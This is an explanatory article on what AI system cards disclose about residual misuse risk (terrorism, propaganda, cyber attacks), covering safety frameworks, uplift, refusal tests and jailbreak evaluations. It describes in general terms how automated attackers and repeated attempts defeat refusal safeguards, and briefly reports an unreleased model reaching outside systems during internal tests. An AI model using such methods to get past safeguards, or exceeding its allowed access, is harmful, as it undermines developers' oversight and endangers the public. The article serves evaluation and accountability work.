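# What AI developers disclose about remaining misuse risks: help for terrorists, propaganda and cheaper cyber attacks

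## What is a system card, and what does it mean by residual risk?

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards are in place. Part of each card for a highly capable model covers misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with the model's help. The kinds of misuse discussed here are help for terrorists, propaganda, and cyber attacks made cheaper because a model does some of the work. Safeguards do not stop every attempt, and the risk that remains once they are in place is called residual risk. A card is usually the only public account of that risk from people with inside access to the model.

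### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to go with any trained model, and was presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. The
card had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues were worried about errors. Commercial face-detection systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and nobody outside the companies could have known beforehand, so their main demand was for results broken down by group. The two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments.

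None of the nine headings covers deliberate misuse. The closest is a line for "out-of-scope uses", which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to use a model on very short texts. They had in mind a reader who might misuse a model by accident.

Unlike a smile detector, which does one job, a chatbot is a model inside a product, surrounded by filters, account checks and connections to other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the system card. The argument for system cards is that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a description of the model alone misses much of that risk. The name "system card" is a poor guide to what a document contains. Meta's own 22 cards mostly explain how Facebook and Instagram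 choose what to show people, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for a long safety report on a new model. Google has kept the name "model card", and Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that the lack of a common structure confuses anyone who tries to compare products.

Only some of a developer's safeguards, the measures it takes against misuse, are part of the model itself. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous content, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. A card that described only the model would leave these out.

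### Who writes a card, what it contains and when it appears

A model's developer writes its system card. A fairly typical example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced the model's release. It starts with an overview, followed by sections on training data, internal use, unsafe requests, robustness, health advice, factual errors and alignment (whether the model itself behaves as intended), and then a long section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The assessment of dangerous capabilities only begins on page 71. Readers interested in misuse have to combine that assessment with the earlier pages on unsafe requests and robustness. The layout also changes between cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, the capability assessment is near the front.

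Some sections report work by outsiders. The Astra card has headings for tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models. But the developer decides what goes in the card. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They add that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential (a full account of a weapons test would itself be a hazard), they propose giving auditors access to what the public cannot see, rather than publishing everything.

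Cards also change. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September. One revision corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another added an appendix on two further models. Nor does every release get a card of its own:

- GPT-5.2, in December 2025, came with OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).
- For GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) treated the results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model run with more computation, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the difference could matter.
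- GPT-5.6 had two cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) appeared on 26 June with a release to a small group of partners, and the full card followed on 9 July.

OpenAI collects its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. In late 2026 the page listed eight recent items, and several were updates or addenda to existing cards, so a quotation from a system card needs a date.

### Risk before and after safeguards

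Much of the vocabulary in system cards comes from safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model has them. In its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025.

Most of these policies start from threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. In one example, a person with an undergraduate science degree tries to make a known pathogen, and the model corrects mistakes that would otherwise have ended the project. That example is specific enough to test because it identifies an actor and a step, whereas "terrorists might use AI" is too vague to be a threat model. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold,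 a level of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies had thresholds when METR compared them.

Thresholds usually rest on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with what was available without it. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline chosen. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR quotes, measures help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Google DeepMind's uses a baseline "without generative AI". Under these definitions, a model can give large uplift even if a rival's model would have given the same answer. Including competitors' models in the baseline would be worse, because each developer could then report an uplift near zero even if all of them together had made attacks much easier.

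Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Capability thresholds concern inherent risk. Google DeepMind makes this explicit by defining its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". A developer that reports crossing a threshold therefore needs to make a further claim, about its safeguards, to describe the risk of the product customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states, without giving a figure, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

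SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the difference between the two kinds of risk on a single model. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several variants of the model. One had no biological safeguards, one had the external classifiers turned off, and others had the full set of safeguards that customers would get. The model was highly capable in biology. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, while every variant with production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the classifiers provided nearly all the protection on that task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

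### Residual risk as a product

It helps to write residual risk out as a multiplication:

**residual risk = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × harm**

Attempts are the number of times people try to get harmful help in a given period. Uplift is how much the model's answer raises a person's chance of succeeding. Harm is the damage if the person succeeds. Inherent risk is the same product with the second factor set to one, since every attempt gets through without safeguards.

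Suppose, for illustration, that people send a model 1,000 harmful requests and the safeguards stop 98 per cent, so 20 get through. Suppose also that giving a useful answer to someone able to use it adds one percentage point to the chance of a successful attack, and that a successful attack injures 50 people.

The safeguards stopped 98 per cent of requests in each of the following cases, but the expected toll differs. If all twenty answers went to people able and willing to attack, it is 20 × 0.01 × 50, or 10 injuries. If one went to a would-be attacker and the other nineteen to students, novelists and curious people, it is 0.5 injuries. If the recipients could have found and used all twenty answers in any university library, the uplift is zero, and so is the expected toll.

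Such safeguards cut the risk fifty-fold only if the twenty who get through are a fair sample of the thousand, and there is little reason to expect that. In the case with a single would-be attacker among the thousand, the expected toll without safeguards is 0.5 injuries. If he gets through because he is the most persistent, the expected toll with safeguards is still 0.5, since the 980 people turned away were never going to hurt anyone. The selection can also work in the developer's favour. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flags the right people, the attacker's chance of getting through is much lower than the average of 2 per cent.

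If a safeguard stops 98 per cent of single attempts, a person who tries fifty times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since one way of phrasing a request may fail every time, and a monitored account may be shut down before the fiftieth try. Still, it matters whether a safeguard's success rate is measured per attempt or per person. OpenAI allows for repeated attempts in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. An automated attacker gets a limited number of attempts and adapts its approach between them, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

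Multiplying the factors has limits because they are not independent, as the persistent attacker shows. A strict calculation would add up the risk person by person instead of multiplying averages. Safeguards also affect more than one factor. Closing accounts reduces attempts, and giving a vague answer instead of a detailed one reduces uplift. The developer also knows some factors better than others. It can estimate the second and third in tests, but it has to assume the harm. It sees attempts only on its own service, and sees none with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

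### Can, will, and harm

Readers of system cards often confuse the claims that the model can do something dangerous, that it will do so when asked, and that someone will be harmed as a result.

The first is about capability and the second about what might loosely be called willingness. A model can have either one without the other. SecureBio found a highly capable model that refused when its production safeguards were on, while a weak model could answer every question about explosives and get the chemistry wrong. The two can also change separately from one version to the next. OpenAI placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, but the commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it adjusted the newer model's refusals after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

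Developers test a model's capability and its safety behaviour under different conditions. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it assesses capability at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and safety behaviour at the lowest setting in use, because that covers the vast majority of usage. Both choices are sensible, but an attacker would presumably choose the highest setting, and the two figures can't simply be multiplied to estimate risk because they describe the model in different states.

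The usual measure of willingness is the safe completion rate, the share of test requests for which the model's response breaks no safety rule, whether or not it refuses outright. For Astra, at least, one minus this rate should not be put into the product as the chance of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI built the main set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes the model look worse than it is in ordinary use, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran those tests without the system-level safeguards, including the classifiers that a real user would meet, so the rates make the deployed system look worse than it is. The rates also don't cover determined attackers. The jailbreak tests are a better guide to those, but OpenAI ran them without the system-level safeguards too. The safe completion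 rates can be used to compare a model with its predecessor on the same questions, which is how OpenAI presents them.

A typical card supports the first statement best, because capability tests aim at an upper bound and the developer compares the results with a threshold it wrote down beforehand. But OpenAI wrote only that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which commits the company to the matching safeguards but is a weaker claim than finding that the models have that capability. A card partly supports the second statement, since its evidence is good for the test conditions but uncertain beyond them.

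The card does not support the third statement with measurements. A developer may argue in the card that little harm will follow, and the argument may be good, but the evidence for it would have to include how many people tried to misuse the model, who they were and what they did afterwards. The developer has almost none of that evidence for a new model on the day of release, when the card normally appears.

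## Which misuse risks do developers disclose, and how has the list changed?

### The GPT-4 card of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card covering twelve areas of risk, including false statements, privacy and economic effects. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which accompanied the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), drew on more than 50 outside experts, who had tested early versions of the model and precursors of the launched version. It focused on two versions, an early one with few safeguards and the one OpenAI launched. Because it often described risks from the early version, it already separated inherent from residual risk, though it didn't use those terms.

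OpenAI gave violent extremism no heading of its own. It listed material "useful for planning attacks or violence" under harmful content, as something testers could get from the early version. It also printed, under disinformation, a request for a social-media comment recruiting for al-Qaeda. The early version wrote three comments, and the launch version refused. OpenAI admitted to cherry-picking its examples, so they show that the failure was possible but not how common it was. The main fields it recruited testers from included disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk and education, but not terrorism.

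OpenAI was blunter about propaganda. Its testers' results suggested that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It could plan a campaign, tailor messages to a particular person and write in favour of autocratic governments in several languages, although its tendency to invent facts made it less useful where reliability mattered. OpenAI's assessment was partly an extrapolation from the older GPT-3. Researchers had found that model's political appeals nearly as effective as human ones, and OpenAI expected GPT-4 to do better.

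OpenAI did not think GPT-4 was vastly better than earlier models at helping with cyber attacks, but saw a continuing trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack". These were basic steps, such as drafting phishing emails, explaining known weaknesses in software and summarising stolen data. Outside experts found the model poor at building working exploits, and it was no better than existing tools at scouting a target or moving through its network.

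The card also had a section on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research without losing accuracy. They thought it would most help individuals or groups without scientific training. OpenAI said in a footnote that it was focusing on unconventional weapons, but that language models could also contribute to conventional ones such as small arms.

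None of these findings automatically triggered any action. METR dates the first safety framework to September 2023, six months after the card, so OpenAI had no capability thresholds to compare its results with.

### What the safety frameworks track

The frameworks that followed were narrower than the GPT-4 card. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, and eleven covered cyber attacks if Cohere's entry for malware counts. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation or persuasion, and none named conventional attacks. xAI's broad category of "malicious use" could include conventional attacks, but METR's examples for it are cyber weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

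These documents mention terrorists, usually in connection with unconventional weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two biological and chemical thresholds and links the lower one to the risk of an increase in "biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) illustrates malicious use with a hypothetical terrorist group that wants to make chemical weapons.

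OpenAI has even shortened its list of unconventional weapons. Its first framework, a beta version, tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats together. The April 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological threats to "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not set thresholds for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, explains that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. xAI gave similar reasons in 2025 for not testing radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. These reasons are strong for a nuclear bomb but weaker for a device that only scatters radioactive material, which needs neither fissile material nor classified knowledge. In 2023, OpenAI's testers had obtained basic information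 about such devices from GPT-4.

### Coverage by developer in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are one model with two levels of biological and cyber safeguards. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2, and the commentator Zvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

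Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) assesses chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta could not rule out "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower". Meta's framework does not list propaganda as a risk domain, although the company runs Facebook and Instagram.

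Google announced a new threshold for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on manipulation that includes a capability test. In the table, a "refusal test" is any test of whether the model's answers to harmful requests stay within the rules.

| Developer and date | Chemical and biological weapons | Conventional attack planning | Propaganda | Cyber attacks |
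|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and cards to November 2026 | Threshold | No threshold; general refusal tests | No threshold; usage rules and monitoring | Threshold |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Threshold | No threshold; general refusal tests | No threshold; refusal and capability tests | Capability tests and safeguards; no level in the card's summary |
| Google, framework as updated April 2026 | Threshold | Absent from the framework | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Threshold |
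| Meta, June 2026 | Threshold | Absent from the framework's domains | Absent from the framework's domains | Threshold |
| xAI, April 2026 | Thresholds in the framework; the card gives scores but no level | General refusal tests | Capability test; no level | Thresholds in the framework; the card gives scores but no level |
| DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), December 2025 | No framework in METR's count | No framework in METR's count | No framework in METR's count | No framework in METR's count |

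None of the twelve companies METR listed was from China or the European Union. This shows only that DeepSeek and Mistral had not published thresholds by then, since a developer can run refusal tests without a framework.

Unlike most developers, Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from its verdicts under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The summary for Opus 5.5 compares the model with earlier ones and describes the safeguards, but assigns no level comparable to CB-1. The safeguards may be just as strict, but a reader can't tell what result would have led Anthropic to tighten them further.

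xAI measures its model against its competitors. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on a set of hacking exercises, and concluded that the model does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. This is the baseline problem again, with competitors' models counted in the baseline.

For cyber attacks, OpenAI's thresholds cover only part of what it described in 2023. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Skilled labour is one such bottleneck, so this is in effect a threshold about cost. But material help with known methods of attack can still fall in the lowest of the three tiers in OpenAI's governance framework. Help with phishing emails, the GPT-4 card's example of a cheaper step, would presumably fall there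 too. Developers deal with such requests mainly through refusals. Meta, for example, reports a separate refusal score for social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access.

### What depends on having a threshold

A threshold commits the developer to a response in advance. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At "Critical", the highest level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by 19 August OpenAI had paused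 its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. An unreleased model that had reached outside systems during internal tests also contributed to the pause. Still, the finding obliged OpenAI to act, and outsiders could check its response against a published rule.

Refusal tests carry no such obligation. Anthropic found that, in conversations of several turns, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert attempts to change what a population believes or does. Anthropic released the model, and this may have been reasonable, because the summary does not give the size of the decline and it may have been trivial. But Anthropic had not set a threshold for influence operations from which readers could judge how large a decline was too large.

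### Why conventional attacks and propaganda fall outside

OpenAI has published the most explicit account of how it chooses categories. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
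- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI does not assess conventional terrorism against each criterion, but it would fail at least two. People could plan shootings, bombings and vehicle attacks in 2021 without a chatbot, and such attacks rarely kill thousands. An engineered pathogen made by a novice would meet all five criteria. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms.

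There are good reasons for this. A framework that tracked every crime would need hundreds of thresholds, most of them based on weak tests. Conventional attack planning is also hard to test as a capability, because much of it consists of ordinary tasks that no sensible developer would restrict, such as finding a building's opening hours. What users say about their intentions is often better evidence of danger.

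OpenAI's April 2025 definition does not specify whether the "thousands" of deaths in its severity criterion must come from one event. If they must, the framework could miss a risk made up of many small attacks, even when its expected toll is larger than that of a rare catastrophe. For example, if a model contributed to 200 attacks that each killed ten people, the total would be 2,000 deaths, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

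A lower severity bar has not added conventional attacks to the list either. The definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's governance framework includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large conventional bombing could exceed that, but the framework's categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. So the severity bar can't be the whole explanation. The "net new" criterion is a more convincing one, because it depends on how much the model adds, which may well be very little for conventional attacks. Developers could test this, but leaving the category out of a framework removes one reason to do so.

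### How persuasion lost and regained a place

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, unconventional weapons and model autonomy. Its "Critical" threshold described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The April 2025 version removed persuasion, which is in neither the three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) nor the five Research Categories. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

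OpenAI's stated reason for removing persuasion was that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. Zvi rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but says OpenAI is still responsible for its part. He argues that a model at the old Critical threshold, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, would be dangerous by any standard, including OpenAI's new one. He also reports that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to evaluate the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer depends heavily on how one asks.

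Zvi is right about the extreme case, but OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its tracked list makes more sense for the models of the time. Ordinary propaganda works slowly, other people can answer it, and governments ran influence operations long before 2021, so it fails at least the "net new" criterion. The disagreement is about whether to track a capability before it is dangerous. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, discussing autonomous replication, Zvi calls it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". OpenAI's Research Categories seem designed for capabilities that are not yet dangerous, so leaving persuasion out of them is harder to defend than removing it from the tracked list.

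Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe gave a milder interpretation, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or include it in its existing guidelines on how people may use its models. He added that it remained to be seen how that would work in politics.

Google moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when Flynn and colleagues announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, likely causing severe harm. They said the threshold built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people, so Google evidently thought it could measure manipulation well enough to set one. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner.

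Google's threshold covers less propaganda than its name suggests. It concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model", which describes a chatbot influencing the person talking to it. Read literally, it does not cover an operator who has a model write ten thousand posts for people who will never use the model. That operator needs cheap, passable text and may not need a very persuasive model.

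In August 2025 xAI was already testing models for "persuasiveness", on the grounds that people could abuse a persuasive model to manipulate others at scale. The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 has a section called "Harmful manipulation", which warns of large-scale disinformation campaigns but uses the same test, a word game in which one model tries to trick another. xAI concluded from a low score that the model poses no significant risk of this kind, but a game between two models is weak evidence of how a model would affect human populations.

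Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents because of legal requirements. OpenAI's governance framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. The framework sets three tiers each for cyber offence and unconventional weapons but none for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release.

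For influence operations, this argument is stronger than the one about severity. A single persuasive post looks the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service asked for it, and the signs of an operation, such as linked accounts and repeated themes, appear only once the model is in use. But the argument only concerns where to put safeguards, and a developer that relies on monitoring can still measure before release how much a model would help an operation. Anthropic does this with a simulated covert campaign. It tested a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training and found it more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

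## How do developers measure whether a model would help a terrorist?

None of the safety frameworks that METR compared has a threshold for shootings, bombings or vehicle attacks. For these attacks, developers mostly measure willingness, by asking a model for help with violence and counting how often it gives any. For chemical and biological weapons, they also measure capability, and researchers have run trials in which people attempt part of the work with or without a model, which is the only direct way to measure uplift (how much the model helps).

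### The steps of a refusal test

A refusal test starts with a set of requests that the model should not fulfil. The simplest way to build the set is to write requests from a list of forbidden subjects. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists twelve, including "Violent crimes or terrorist acts". Three others cover things terrorists do: making explosives and other weapons, damaging critical infrastructure, and building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By April 2026, when xAI published its card for Grok 4.20, the set contained several thousand requests in six languages. Each was a single message with no conversation before it.

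The developer then decides which safeguards to leave on. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast with a safety system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. It told the model to refuse requests that clearly showed intent to commit one of the listed crimes. Customers who build on the model get a similar prompt, so the test resembles real use. OpenAI leaves its system-level safeguards off to test whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. xAI's score therefore covers more of the product than OpenAI's, which measures how the model was trained to behave. This is one reason not to compare the two companies' numbers.

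Next, a grader, usually another model, checks the answers. xAI's grader decides whether Grok assisted or refused. OpenAI's grader checks whether the answer breaks a policy, so an answer passes if it gives harmless background but leaves out the dangerous part. Graders make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

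Such mistakes matter a lot when scores are close to perfect. Suppose a model gives 5 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the grader flags all five but also 1 per cent of the safe answers. That makes about 15 flagged answers, so the developer will publish a score of 0.985 instead of 0.995. A grader that misses unsafe answers makes the model look safer than it is.

Finally, developers turn the grades into a score. OpenAI reports the share of safe answers, while xAI reports the share of requests that the model answered. xAI's figure was 0.00 for both Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.20, and no higher than 0.02 when common ways of getting round refusals were added to the requests.

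These are good results, but a rounded average over many crimes can hide a higher failure rate on one of them, and xAI gives no separate score for terrorism. If the set held 3,000 requests, the model could have answered 14 of them and still scored 0.00. If the twelve subjects were equally common and all 14 answers were about terrorist acts, the model would have answered 5.6 per cent of the requests on that subject. This is unlikely, but the published figure does not rule it out.

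A bigger weakness is that xAI trains its models to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, but someone planning an attack has no reason to reveal his intent. A near-perfect score on explicit requests is a minimum standard, since it mainly rules out models that would help anyone who simply asked.

### OpenAI's harder conversations

OpenAI ran into the same problem with its earlier standard tests, on which its models had come close to perfect scores. It now relies mainly on the difficult conversations it calls Production Benchmarks. In August 2026, OpenAI published these scores for the share of safe answers:

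| Model | Violent illicit behaviour | Nonviolent illicit behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.957 | 0.990 |

Every model did worse on violence than on nonviolent crime. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 41 in 1,000 conversations about violence and only 3 in 1,000 of those about nonviolent crime. Updates also made a large difference. GPT-5.5 Instant originally failed on 87 in 1,000 conversations about violence, but on 33 after the June update, so a launch-day score can be badly out of date within months.

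OpenAI's table lists extremism separately, with scores of 0.943 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.925 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant. In December 2025, OpenAI had reported a perfect 1.000 on extremism for both versions of GPT-5.2. OpenAI changes the conversations, graders and policies between cards and warns readers not to compare scores across them, so the lower scores don't show that the newer models are worse. A perfect score also gives a developer reason to look for harder questions.

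OpenAI has sometimes run a different test on representative conversations to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Using the mix of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy even without other safeguards, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. This method suits harassment, which is common, but would be of little use for attack planning, because would-be attackers are so rare that a representative sample might not contain one.

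OpenAI also tests the model with users who hide their intent, which is closer to how a real attacker might behave. The conversations are about self-harm and violent activities, and the user's intent is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. The model has to notice it and de-escalate. OpenAI repeats the test with a safeguard it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. GPT-6 Astra showed what OpenAI called significant gains on all of these test sets.

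A model that can use other software may do some of the harmful work before refusing in its final message, so OpenAI's agentic tests grade the model's actions as well as its answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask an agent to help with "violent attack planning" or fraud. OpenAI found that Astra did as well as Sol or better across all its safety evaluations. These results are decent evidence of progress, but they do little to show that the remaining failures are rare enough.

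Another limit of refusal scores is that a model that refused everything would get full marks, even though it would be useless to a historian of terrorism or a parent worried about what a son is reading. OpenAI therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reported that Astra improved on both.

Jailbreak resistance declined in GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to adjust that model's refusals, and also in the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A separate version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations followed on 23 November. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version did better than GPT-6 Sol on harmful requests combining text and images, except for a small drop on extremism. It also refused legitimate requests slightly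 more often in difficult cases.

The drop on extremism may be noise. When Astra's score on hate fell in the same kind of image test, OpenAI found that the change was not statistically significant. The decline in jailbreak resistance is more serious because it means OpenAI can't infer much from Astra's good results about how its successor will behave, and has to repeat the tests for each version.

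### Fixed jailbreaks and persistent attackers

Jailbreak tests, unlike most of the requests described so far, involve a determined attempt to defeat the model's training. In its older version of these tests, OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with forbidden requests and graded the answers in the usual way. Many of the combinations had become too easy, so OpenAI removed those that all its models had handled safely.

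To test Astra, OpenAI told other models to write prompts that would get past the defences of earlier GPT models. It collected a fixed set of these prompts on violence, biology and cybersecurity. Half came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not have done well on that half merely by learning patterns in that model's prompts during training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra across the set.

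The comparison with older models makes Astra look better than it should, though. OpenAI built the set from attacks meant to beat those older models, and acknowledges that their lower scores are expected for this reason. A new model could resist most of these attacks even if it were no more robust overall. A fair comparison would give attackers as much time to find attacks that work on Astra as they had with the older models.

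OpenAI's multi-turn test, which uses an automated attacker that changes tactics as it goes, comes closer to that fair comparison. OpenAI plots how often the model resists all of the attacker's attempts as the number allowed increases.

If a model responds safely with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it responds safely to all *n* attempts with probability *pⁿ*. For a model that responds safely 99 per cent of the time, the probability of 100 safe responses in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An attacker who tries 100 times will therefore probably succeed at least once, even though the model's score looks excellent.

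| Safe answers per attempt | Survives 10 attempts | Survives 100 attempts | Survives 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | less than 0.0001 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To keep an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts to 1 per cent, the model can fail on no more than about one attempt in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of test conversations, so a set of a few thousand requests is too small.

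Real attempts are not independent, so the table can overstate or understate how often the model survives. An average of 99 per cent could mean that every request has a 1 per cent chance of working, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating the same request 100 times does not help the attacker, and the model still survives with probability 0.99. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the model would survive less often than the table suggests.

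This is why OpenAI's plot is more useful than a single score. It shows roughly the ordinary success rate for one attempt, and then how that rate changes as attackers make more attempts. If the curve flattens, extra attempts are achieving little. If it falls faster than *pⁿ*, that would suggest attackers are learning. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI had kept out of training.

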